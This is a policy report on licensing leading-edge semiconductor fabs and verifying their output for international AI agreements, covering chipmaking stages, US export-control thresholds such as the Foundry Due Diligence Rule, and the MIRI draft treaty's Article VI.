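# Licensing Leading-Edge Chip Fabs and Monitoring Their Declared Output

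## How AI chips are made and what inspectors would check

AI accelerators are chips built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) have their chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The foundry makes them in a leading-edge fab, a factory that runs the most advanced manufacturing processes. For almost all leading accelerators, the foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

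So few factories can make leading-edge AI chips that several draft agreements on AI would control them directly. A fab would need a licence to operate and would declare what it makes and who buys it, and inspectors would check the declarations. Nobody runs such a scheme today. Existing export controls govern who may receive a chip or a chipmaking machine, but they don't limit a factory's total output.

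### From blank wafer to working accelerator

Nvidia's B300 is a convenient chip to follow. It made up 63% of Nvidia's accelerator sales by unit at the end of 2025, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip supply.

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. TSMC prints many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A B300 needs two dies, which TSMC makes using a process from its 5 nm family that it markets as "4nm". These numbers name a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

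The fab prints chips layer by layer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film from a patterned plate called a mask. The fab etches that pattern into the material underneath, sometimes fires ions into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts, strips off the leftover resist, adds new material, and repeats the process for the next layer. A chip design needs a mask set, with one mask for each patterned layer. Each mask set is specific to one design, which matters for inspection because a fab cannot print B300 dies with the masks for a phone processor.

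*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, describes chipmaking as a process of thousands of steps that can take more than three months. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis describes a very large fab as having about 250,000 wafers in progress at once and finishing about 100,000 a month. If wafers enter as fast as they leave, each spends an average of two and a half months in the fab. An inspector visiting on any given day would therefore find more than two months' output unfinished inside the plant.

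Wafers move between machines in lots, usually of 25 in a sealed carrier, and the factory's software logs each lot at each step. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which according to SemiAnalysis delivers one-fourteenth as many photons as the older deep ultraviolet light at the same dose. Having fewer photons leaves random defects in the pattern, so engineers inspect wafers throughout production and adjust individual tools and recipes. A fab therefore already keeps a very detailed history of its wafers for manufacturing purposes, though outsiders may not be able to trust it.

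When the last layer is done, a tester touches fine probes to every die and records which ones work. The share that work is the yield. Epoch AI puts it at 50–85% for advanced nodes, and yields are lower for larger dies. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer has room for 60 large dies, that each accelerator needs two, and that 90% survive packaging. At a 50% yield, 1,000 wafers give 13,500 accelerators. At 85%, they give about 23,000. A fab that achieved an 85% yield but declared 50% would leave more than 9,000 accelerators off its books, even if it declared every wafer.

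A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and the good ones go on to advanced packaging. An accelerator needs fast memory, so the packaging plant places the logic dies next to stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The B300 carries 288 GB of HBM. The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far denser connections than ordinary packaging, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. If the join fails, both the dies and the memory are scrap. A final test determines which finished packages the foundry or its partners can ship.

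Epoch AI estimates that wafer test and dicing take one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final test take about eight more. Including the time in the fab, the total is 20 to 23 weeks, or roughly five months, from blank wafer to working accelerator. Inspectors can count something different at each stage.

| Stage | Typical time | Who does it for leading accelerators | What an inspector could count |
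| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer fabrication | About 11 weeks | TSMC | Blank wafers in, lots in progress, finished wafers out, mask sets in use |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | More widely spread | Working and failed dies from each wafer |
| HBM production | In parallel | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sent to each packaging plant |
| Packaging, assembly, final test | About 8 weeks | TSMC for the CoWoS step | Dies and memory stacks in, accelerators and scrap out |

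### How concentrated production is

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC holds about 90% of world capacity for logic wafers at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85–95%. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. There are also few sites. TSMC lists six very large 300 mm fabs in Taiwan, two more at its subsidiaries in Nanjing and Arizona, and another at a majority-owned company, and only some of these run leading-edge processes. *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, from the trade blog Borecraft, names two locations for the newest node, 2 nm, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

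These fabs mostly make chips other than AI accelerators, though. TSMC's *Company Profile* reports that the company made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, with a yearly capacity of more than 17 million wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's leading-edge logic capacity that year. By Epoch AI's wafer counts, that 10% is about 345,000 wafers, or about 2% of TSMC's total capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined.

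Unlike at the wafer stage, the same four designers account for most of the demand later in production, taking about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. An inspector in a wafer fab has to pick out accelerators from among phone, laptop and networking chips, whereas nearly everything on a CoWoS line is an accelerator. Packaging plants are therefore an attractive second place to inspect, perhaps more attractive than the early proposals recognised.

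Wafer output is also changing quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 works out at about 133,000 3 nm wafers a month from TSMC. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that the company was heading for 180,000 a month by early in the fourth quarter, with 2 nm output approaching 100,000 by year-end. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm, so Epoch AI expects accelerators to take a growing share of the most advanced wafers.

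### Who has proposed monitoring fabs

Proposals to monitor chip production date from at least the spring of 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns every AI chip, to be started by monitoring production lines at high-end fabs. A month later, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapted methods from nuclear treaties to chip production, though Baker stressed that this was a demonstration of feasibility and not a policy suggestion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed fab inspections among ten ways to check compliance. Fuller schemes followed in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combined production licences and quotas with a register of fabs and a ledger of wafer batches.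 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a complete draft treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include caps on output. The count for inspections looks slightly low, because it leaves out Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose scheme has inspectors check ledgers against factory output. None of these schemes is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

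### The argument for monitoring, in six premises

The proposals differ in what they would do with the information. Some want a cap on production, others only a record of where the chips go. The case for getting the information at the fab is much the same in all of them, and it rests on six premises:

1. The relevant fabs are few and known.
2. Governments can make their operation conditional on a licence.
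3. Inspectors can count their output.
4. Inspectors can tell accelerators from other chips.
5. Inspectors can identify the customers.
6. Governments would find an undeclared fab.

If all six hold, an international body could know how many accelerators the world makes and who first receives them. Most of the proposals add checks at data centres because the body would still not know what anyone then does with the chips.

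The claim that there are few fabs is well supported if the rules cover only the newest processes. Shavit drew the line at 14 nm and counted fewer than two dozen capable facilities worldwide in 2023. Epoch AI's 90% figure for TSMC applies to processes at 5 nm and below. Covering older processes adds fabs, companies and countries, so whether the fabs are few depends partly on what the rules cover.

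Licensing has had much less scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to precedents such as the production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, but those quotas bind companies inside one country. Koopmanschap and Barten judge control of new chip production to be technically feasible today, but say they did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. Another difficulty is that the draft treaty puts the United States and China at the head of its coalition, while most of the capacity is in Taiwan.

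Counting the world's cutting-edge AI chips is difficult from outside the fab, although Shavit thought it might be relatively straightforward. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's 3 nm wafer shipments from the company's revenue and an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly estimates for 2025 exceed SemiAnalysis's by 4% to 13%, with a gap of 15,000 wafers even in the closest quarter. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could set an upper limit on a fab's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This limit would expose an absurd declaration but not a modest lie. An actual count requires people or instruments inside the fab to track wafers through production, and it must account for uncertainty about yield.

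Even a perfect wafer count would miss accelerators that a fab declared as something else, and the 10% share shows how much room there is to hide them. One percent of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2025 was about 34,000 wafers, enough for more than 600,000 B300-type accelerators on the illustrative figures above and a yield in the middle of Epoch AI's range. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors take sample chips partway through production and check them against the rules. This is sensible, but inspectors would need a way to recognise an accelerator from a half-finished wafer or a design file, and foundries guard both closely.

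A foundry knows who pays for its wafers, but the company named on the order may not be the one that ends up with the chips. Broadcom has long been Google's manufacturing partner for its accelerators, and Amazon's chip division works with outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Ownership becomes even harder to trace once chips leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips could be matched to the companies that own them. A fab's sales records would help close that gap only if each later buyer were also recorded, so Shavit proposed tracking wafers and dies through dicing and packaging, with the most recent holder answerable for anything that goes missing.

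The last premise carries a different risk, because every declared account would still be accurate if a state had a hidden fab. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full international safeguards, but the older inspection system repeatedly missed plants that states had never declared. Inspectors later investigated such plants in four countries, and in three of them the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Chip fabs should be harder to hide than those plants were, at least for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because the plant is so large and complex, and they expect that to last for some years. They think it will become easier as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, but argue that secret data centres would by then already be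 harder to find than secret fabs.

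## Which fabs and which chips a licence would cover

The wording of an agreement has to settle which factories need a licence and, inside those factories, which chips inspectors must count.

### What would make a fab need a licence

A government could base the licence requirement on what a fab can make, what it does make, or what equipment it has. US export law already has definitions that could be used for each. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out most of them in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

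A capability trigger would cover every fab able to run a sufficiently advanced process. For logic chips, BIS sets the threshold at the 16/14 nm node or below, or at any chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon as fins or stacked sheets. Transistor shape is the more reliable criterion because it is visible under an electron microscope, whereas BIS has to define node names by reference to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap. A capability trigger would also cover production lines that make only phone processors. This would mean a lot of paperwork for harmless products, but such a line could start making accelerators once it had the right mask set.

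An output trigger would apply only to fabs that make covered chips, meaning chips that the licence limits or requires the fab to track. It would burden the fewest companies. But inspectors would visit only fabs that reported making covered chips, so if a fab began making accelerators without reporting it, nobody would be on site to notice.

An equipment trigger would be based on lithography machines. BIS's list covers any machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, including EUV machines. It also covers machines that use wavelengths of 193 nm or longer if they can print features of 45 nm or less and align one layer on another to within 1.5 nm. The standard formula for the smallest feature is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. A 193 nm immersion tool, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, typically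 has an aperture of 1.35 and a smallest feature of about 36 nm, under the 45 nm limit. A dry 193 nm tool with an aperture of 0.93 has a smallest feature of about 52 nm, so the list doesn't cover it.

If an agreement counted only EUV machines, its parties would need a customer list from just one supplier. But they would miss fabs that make fine features by exposing the same layer several times with immersion tools. Counting immersion tools as well would cover those fabs, but also many older ones.

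| Site | What it can make | What it does make | What it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 nm fab making accelerators | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3 nm fab making only phone processors | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| 28 nm logic fab | Missed | Missed | Covered if immersion tools count |
| HBM fab | Missed, unless the law has a memory test | Covered only if HBM is a covered chip | Probably covered |
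| Packaging plant | Missed | Covered only if the law counts assembly as making | Missed |

The capability trigger looks like the best basis for the licence. Regulators could use equipment records to find fabs that should have applied, and output would determine how closely inspectors look at each fab.

### What makes a chip a covered chip

A licensing scheme must also distinguish the chips that matter from the others a licensed fab makes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verification to involve labelling certain chips "AI chips" and excluding others, as US export controls do. Those controls classify chips by four computed measures.

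| Measure | How to compute it | Main US threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the inputs | 4,800 |
| Performance density | TPP ÷ area in mm² of the logic dies that have non-planar transistors | 5.92, if TPP is at least 1,600 |
| Approximated transistor count | Transistors per mm² that the process allows × die area in mm² | 30 billion, summed over all advanced logic dies in the package |
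| Memory bandwidth density | Gigabytes per second ÷ area in mm² of the memory stack or package | More than 2 |

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Engineers count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, which stops a designer from lowering the score by switching to shorter numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the highest score counts.

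Performance density is limited as well so that the rule covers smaller chips. With a TPP limit alone, a designer could sell chips that each scored 4,700 and let the customer buy more of them. Weaker data-centre chips fall into a lower tier if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Exports of these chips need a licence for fewer destinations.

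A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both tiers if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

Of these measures, TPP is the closest to what matters for an AI agreement, but it is also the hardest for a fab to check. BIS notes that contracts can bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is difficult to judge even with the file. A foundry always knows which process it is running and how big the die is, so BIS based its rule for foundries on node and transistor count.

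### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

This rule, which BIS published on 16 January 2025, is the closest existing law to a fab licence. It followed the discovery that dies TSMC had made for another customer were going to Huawei. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

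The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or an outside packaging company wants to export a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or one with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. It then needs a licence wherever the controls on such chips require one. The presumption reaches foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because US law claims jurisdiction over chips that depend on American tools, software or technology. As first issued, the rule gave the exporter three ways to rebut it:

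- An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

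For packages without HBM, the transistor limit is due to rise to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error. The limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. A company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying die area by the density the process allows, though this may greatly overstate the true number. If the estimate is over the limit, the company can get a better one by running standard design software on the layout file.

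BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies. Others can apply to a committee of US agencies, which weighs their compliance record and their ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must agree to let US officials review their sites. "Authorised" is a temporary status for designers that have their headquarters in Taiwan or in listed countries friendly to the United States and have no parent company in an embargoed country.

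Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report identifies the designer, lists the products and quantities sold, and includes a completed vetting form that covers, for example, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. Foundries do not have to report chips made for approved designers. Since Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon are approved, most of the world's leading accelerators do not appear in these reports. An international licensing body would instead want the largest producers to report the most.

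The rule also sets no limit on output, and the companies themselves make the attestations. Its reach is still wide. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the US could refuse the export of an ordinary 14 nm chip because no acceptable party had vouched for it. CSIS also doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce both this rule and the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that BIS issued the same week.

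### Its status in December 2026

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is in force, though this was unclear for much of 2026. In August that year, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS says that announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that nobody could tell whether foundries still had to carry out the checks before shipping unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China.

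BIS was still amending the rule. Authorised status was due to narrow after 13 April 2026, when designers would have to apply for full approval and would keep the temporary status for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December.

A larger change came on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder to rebut. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) gives the most specific account in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Transistor counts from a foundry or packaging company can no longer be used to rebut the presumption if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia,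 Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In those cases, the only remaining route is through an approved or authorised designer.

This removes an option that CSIS had identified for Chinese designers. They could never become approved or authorised themselves, but they could send their dies to an approved packaging company outside China and rely on its count. The rule may change again, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

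### Trying the definitions on real kinds of product

The chip figures in these examples are illustrative, and the thresholds are the American ones.

Suppose a fab makes a 100 mm² phone processor on a process that allows 200 million transistors per mm². The approximated transistor count is 20 billion, so the chip passes. A 160 mm² version has a count of 32 billion and fails, although it is no more useful for training AI. If its AI circuits perform 40 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is only 320. An approved designer can resolve this with a datasheet, but a small unapproved designer depends on the layout file giving a lower count.

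A 600 mm² graphics chip that performs 280 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,480 and a performance density of about 7.5. It is in the stricter tier if sold for data centres but exempt if sold for gaming. At 310 trillion operations a second, its TPP would be 4,960 and it would lose the exemption, though gaming chips can still qualify for a licence exception. Intended market may be a tolerable test for export controls, which also depend on the buyer. In a production licence it would be a serious loophole, because identical chips would count or not depending on how they were marketed.

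If a design is split into four dies of 25 billion transistors each, every die passes separately, but the US test counts all the transistors in the package, which total 100 billion. This works only if someone trustworthy sees the package, so a foundry that ships bare dies cannot do the sum alone. Padding a chip with spare silicon to lower its performance density is expensive. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 would need more than 719 mm² of advanced logic to drop out of both tiers, and attached cheap planar silicon wouldn't count towards that area.

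A cheat would do better to split the design across packages. Chips with a TPP of 1,500 fall below every performance threshold, and ten of them have the same combined score as one chip at 15,000. Networking them costs money and reduces efficiency somewhat, but a state that couldn't get larger chips might accept that. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with data centres, where many small sites could together carry out a large training run. An agreement could address this by limiting the total TPP a fab produces, whatever the size of each chip.

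HBM needs its own test because memory chips have no TPP and fall outside the foundry presumption, which applies to logic. A stack that delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second from 110 mm² has a bandwidth density of about 9 gigabytes a second per mm², far above the limit of 2. The test for the fab can use BIS's definition of advanced memory, which includes dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that let manufacturers stack memory. A logic-only licence would leave out these plants and lose a useful count of how many accelerators anyone could assemble.

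**A packaging plant** prints no transistors, so the usual definitions of a leading-edge fab miss it. But the full transistor count and the presence of HBM become clear at this stage. The US rule therefore applies the presumption to packaging companies as well as foundries. A licensing agreement should probably also require a licence for any plant that joins advanced logic dies to HBM.

### Why the thresholds will need changing

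Ordinary chips get denser with each process generation, so a fixed transistor limit gradually covers more phones and laptops. The planned rise to 40 billion presumably allows for this. But if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, chips below today's limits will start to matter.

Policy can change faster than either. In January, BIS (2026) began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is more than four times the level at which the strictest controls begin.

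Some limits are wrong from the start. In December 2024 BIS defined advanced memory using figures from an industry roadmap, then found that the chips manufacturers were making didn't match it. About six weeks later it raised the cell-size limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres to cover those chips.

A national agency can make that kind of correction almost at once. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with public comments to follow. Parties to a treaty would have to give a technical body similar power in advance, most likely to amend an annex of thresholds. They would also have to decide whether a country with large fabs could block a change. The body would need regular data on new chip designs and on how much computing AI training requires.

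A licence would also have to say which wafers a new limit applies to. BIS ties its transistor limits to the year the export is completed. Production takes about five months, so if a licensing body used the same rule and tightened a limit, wafers that were permitted when they entered the fab could be covered by the time they left. Tying the limit to the date each wafer is started would avoid this, but inspectors would then need a reliable start date for every lot.

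## What a fab licence would require

A licence is a permission that the issuer can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. Proposals for monitoring fabs usually combine licensing with other powers that can exist without it. Suppose a fab starts 11,000 wafers in a month and reports 10,000. If the law only requires a declaration, the fab has filed a false report, but perhaps nobody will notice. A right of inspection lets inspectors look for the other 1,000. A production cap of 10,000 makes the extra wafers illegal even if the fab reports them honestly. If the fab needs a licence, the regulator can also order it to stop, or let it continue only once it has corrected the problem.

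Regulators can also make a fab's permission to operate depend on monitoring. Scher and colleagues point to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are on site. By contrast, a fab that only had a duty to admit inspectors could keep running while it disputed their access.

### Who would issue the licence

In nuclear regulation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that declared nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons, while national governments license the plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors and keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant. The IAEA can report a country for breaking its obligations, but it cannot close a plant.

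Governments could divide fab licensing in the same way, with each party to a treaty passing a law that requires fabs on its territory to hold a licence. The United States has passed domestic laws to carry out other treaties. Congress passed an act in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol. National licensing can use existing courts and police, and gives companies a familiar way to appeal. But the government issuing the licence may depend heavily on the company it regulates, and might itself be receiving the hidden chips. Because China claims Taiwan, a treaty led by Washington and Beijing would also need some way for Taiwan's authorities to issue licences without settling the island's status.

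Under joint licensing, two or more governments would have to approve each fab. This would make it harder for a government to favour its own companies, but it would also let one government delay a licence over an unrelated dispute. The rule for deadlocks matters a lot. If licences lapse unless every government renews them, any one government could close a fab, but if they continue until every government agrees to withdraw them, any one could protect a fab that breaks its licence terms.

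An international body could also issue the licences itself. Every fab would then face the same standards, but the body would have no police and would need the host government to carry out its orders.

The most workable arrangement is probably a national licence that is valid only while an international body certifies that monitoring is working. The host government would keep legal power over the fab, but it couldn't keep the licence valid after inspectors had lost track of production.

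### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 covers chip production. Its second paragraph works like a licence, though the article never uses the word. If the coalition's technical body cannot track and monitor a facility, or has not yet begun to, the facility must stop making AI chips until the body declares that acceptable measures are in place.

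Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer until their installation in a declared cluster. Under the draft, owners must declare any set of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators as a cluster. The draft also covers facilities that could make AI chips, so inspectors could enter a fab that makes only phone processors.

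The power to halt production applies only to AI chips, so the fab can keep making its other products, but someone must check that those products are what the fab claims. If inspectors couldn't monitor the fab before the halt, they can't confirm the halt from inside it either. They would have to enforce it at a later stage of production, by cutting off HBM deliveries or closing the packaging lines that take the fab's dies.

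The rules on sales depend on what is being sold and who is buying it.

| Item | Sale between parties | Sale to anyone outside the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumed approved, but tracked | Presumed refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

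The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a sale of AI chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a production line can make chips for many years, while an AI chip typically lasts only a few. They worry that a country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw, so the Council would assess the risks of both withdrawal and diversion before approving a sale.

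However, the same EUV machine can print both accelerators and phone processors. If a buyer could describe it as phone-chip equipment, the sale would fall under the last row of the table and would not need the Council's review. The draft leaves the definitions of AI chips and production facilities to an annex, which would have to close this loophole. The simplest way would be to treat every machine that can print AI dies as AI equipment.

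The Council may choose to impose annual production limits to prevent a build-up of capacity that would let a country leave the agreement and quickly produce a large stock of chips. The limits are meant to allow for replacing old chips and some expansion for approved uses. However, limiting output does not remove capacity. A fab that could start 20,000 accelerator wafers a month but is held to 5,000 could start the other 15,000 as soon as its government withdrew. Even a fab with no spare capacity could switch from phone processors to accelerators once it had the right masks. Limits on packaging and HBM capacity would do more to prevent a rapid increase in production, because accelerators already use most of both, leaving much less to convert.

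If a company closes a monitored plant or converts it to another use, the technical body oversees the process, and the monitoring duty ends only if the closure or conversion is satisfactory. This matters because machines from a closed fab could be used to equip an undeclared one.

Article VIII of the draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would classify such research as either controlled or prohibited. A fab's licence would then have to specify how much process engineering is allowed. Article VIII could be read strictly enough to forbid routine work to improve yield, but a looser reading would let a fab produce more chips from the same number of wafers.

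Scher and colleagues also considered banning new AI chips, which would reduce the risk of diversion, and they offer a ban as an alternative if monitoring proves infeasible. They prefer monitored production mainly because new chips would still be valuable for running permitted AI services. They also think countries would have more reason to join if they could make and own chips without other states treating this as a threat. Their most convincing point is that a ban would still need inspectors to confirm that the fabs had closed or were making only other chips. Those other chips are made on the same machines, so a ban would reduce monitoring by less than one might expect.

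### American permissions for foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have run fabs for several years under permissions that a government can change. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to advanced fabs in China, including those owned by companies from friendly countries. It softened the effect with temporary waivers. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix's Dalian NAND Factory in China Also Freed from US Sanctions* reported that SK Hynix could receive equipment at its Chinese plants for one year without separate approvals.

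Validated end-user status replaced the waivers. Under this programme, which began in 2007, a committee from the US Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and other agencies vets a company and approves specific items for specific plants. Suppliers can then ship those items to those plants without applying for a licence each time. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the programme to cover most of the American goods, software and technology that the chosen companies needed to make chips in China. The status had no end date. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* called its Nanjing fab's status a "permanent authorization", but warned that the US might still terminate it.

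It did so on 29 August 2025, when BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025) announced that the companies would need licences again. The legal text, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three entities from the list, effective 31 December: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's, and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. Fortune (2025) reported a few days later that TSMC's Nanjing fab had lost its status as well. BIS objected that the companies had a privilege that no American-owned fab had, but did not accuse any of them of breaking a condition. China's Ministry of Commerce protested, but having the fabs in China gave it no say, because the permission concerned American exports.

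BIS gave the companies 120 days to apply for and obtain licences. It said it intended to let them operate their existing fabs but not expand capacity or upgrade technology. According to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025), American officials had proposed to their Korean counterparts a "site license" with annual review. The permissions for 2026 arrived just before the deadline. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported annual licences for Samsung and SK hynix, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China* reported TSMC's announcement that it had received one for its Nanjing fab. TSMC's suppliers therefore don't need to apply individually.

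The annual licences cover only certain equipment and limit the quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At the start of November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027. It also wanted to install equipment in a second Dalian plant, which makes NAND, the type of memory used for storage. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that SK Hynix and BIS disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argued that it would only be filling an empty cleanroom it already had. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade capacity, though his department never formally refused the request.

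SK Hynix had planned to use earnings from Dalian to help cover the roughly $45 billion cost of two NAND plants in New York. On 4 December, The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had abandoned the New York site. The licences for the extra equipment had still not been granted. One of the people who confirmed the decision said a weaker NAND market also contributed.

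These permissions control what goes into a fab. The reported conditions do not limit how many wafers it starts, which chips it makes or who buys them, and they provide none of the production data an inspector would need. Other plants matter more for AI than these. Dalian makes storage memory, and Nanjing makes chips at 16 nm and older nodes. An agreement that copied the American 16/14 nm threshold would still cover Nanjing.

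The permissions also work only while a fab needs American equipment. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were quietly testing Chinese tools, priced 20–30% below Western ones, in case Washington tightened its controls. This matters less for EUV machines, since ASML has no competitor. But a licensing body that relied entirely on controlling equipment would give every fab a reason to find another supplier.

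### What the conditions should say

A fab licence would need to require the fab to submit a register of its machines and a list of its products with their mask sets, and to regularly declare its wafer starts, output and scrap. The fab would also have to admit inspectors and keep its records for a fixed period. BIS already requires exporters to keep theirs for five years. The licence could borrow the MIRI draft's rule that a broken AI chip counts as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction.

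The argument over the Dalian cleanroom shows why a licence should define "capacity" with a number. It could cap wafer starts per month on each process, and the cap would apply whether the company built a new hall, filled an old one or replaced a slow machine with a fast one. "Upgrade" is just as hard to define. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were upgrading existing lines in China and would keep spending on them through 2027, although BIS had said that it did not intend to license technology upgrades. The companies may be using equipment they already have or equipment that needs no American licence. A licensing body concerned with accelerators could avoid having to define "upgrade" by requiring approval for each new process a fab wants to run.

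A long operating licence with an annual review of its quantity limits would probably work better than an annual licence. Annual renewal gives the regulator regular leverage, but a company can't easily plan a plant costing tens of billions of dollars around a permission that expires every year. Renewal also takes far more work than filling in the forms. BIS estimated that its change would add 1,000 licence applications a year, at just under half an hour each, but Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November and drafted several versions of their applications.

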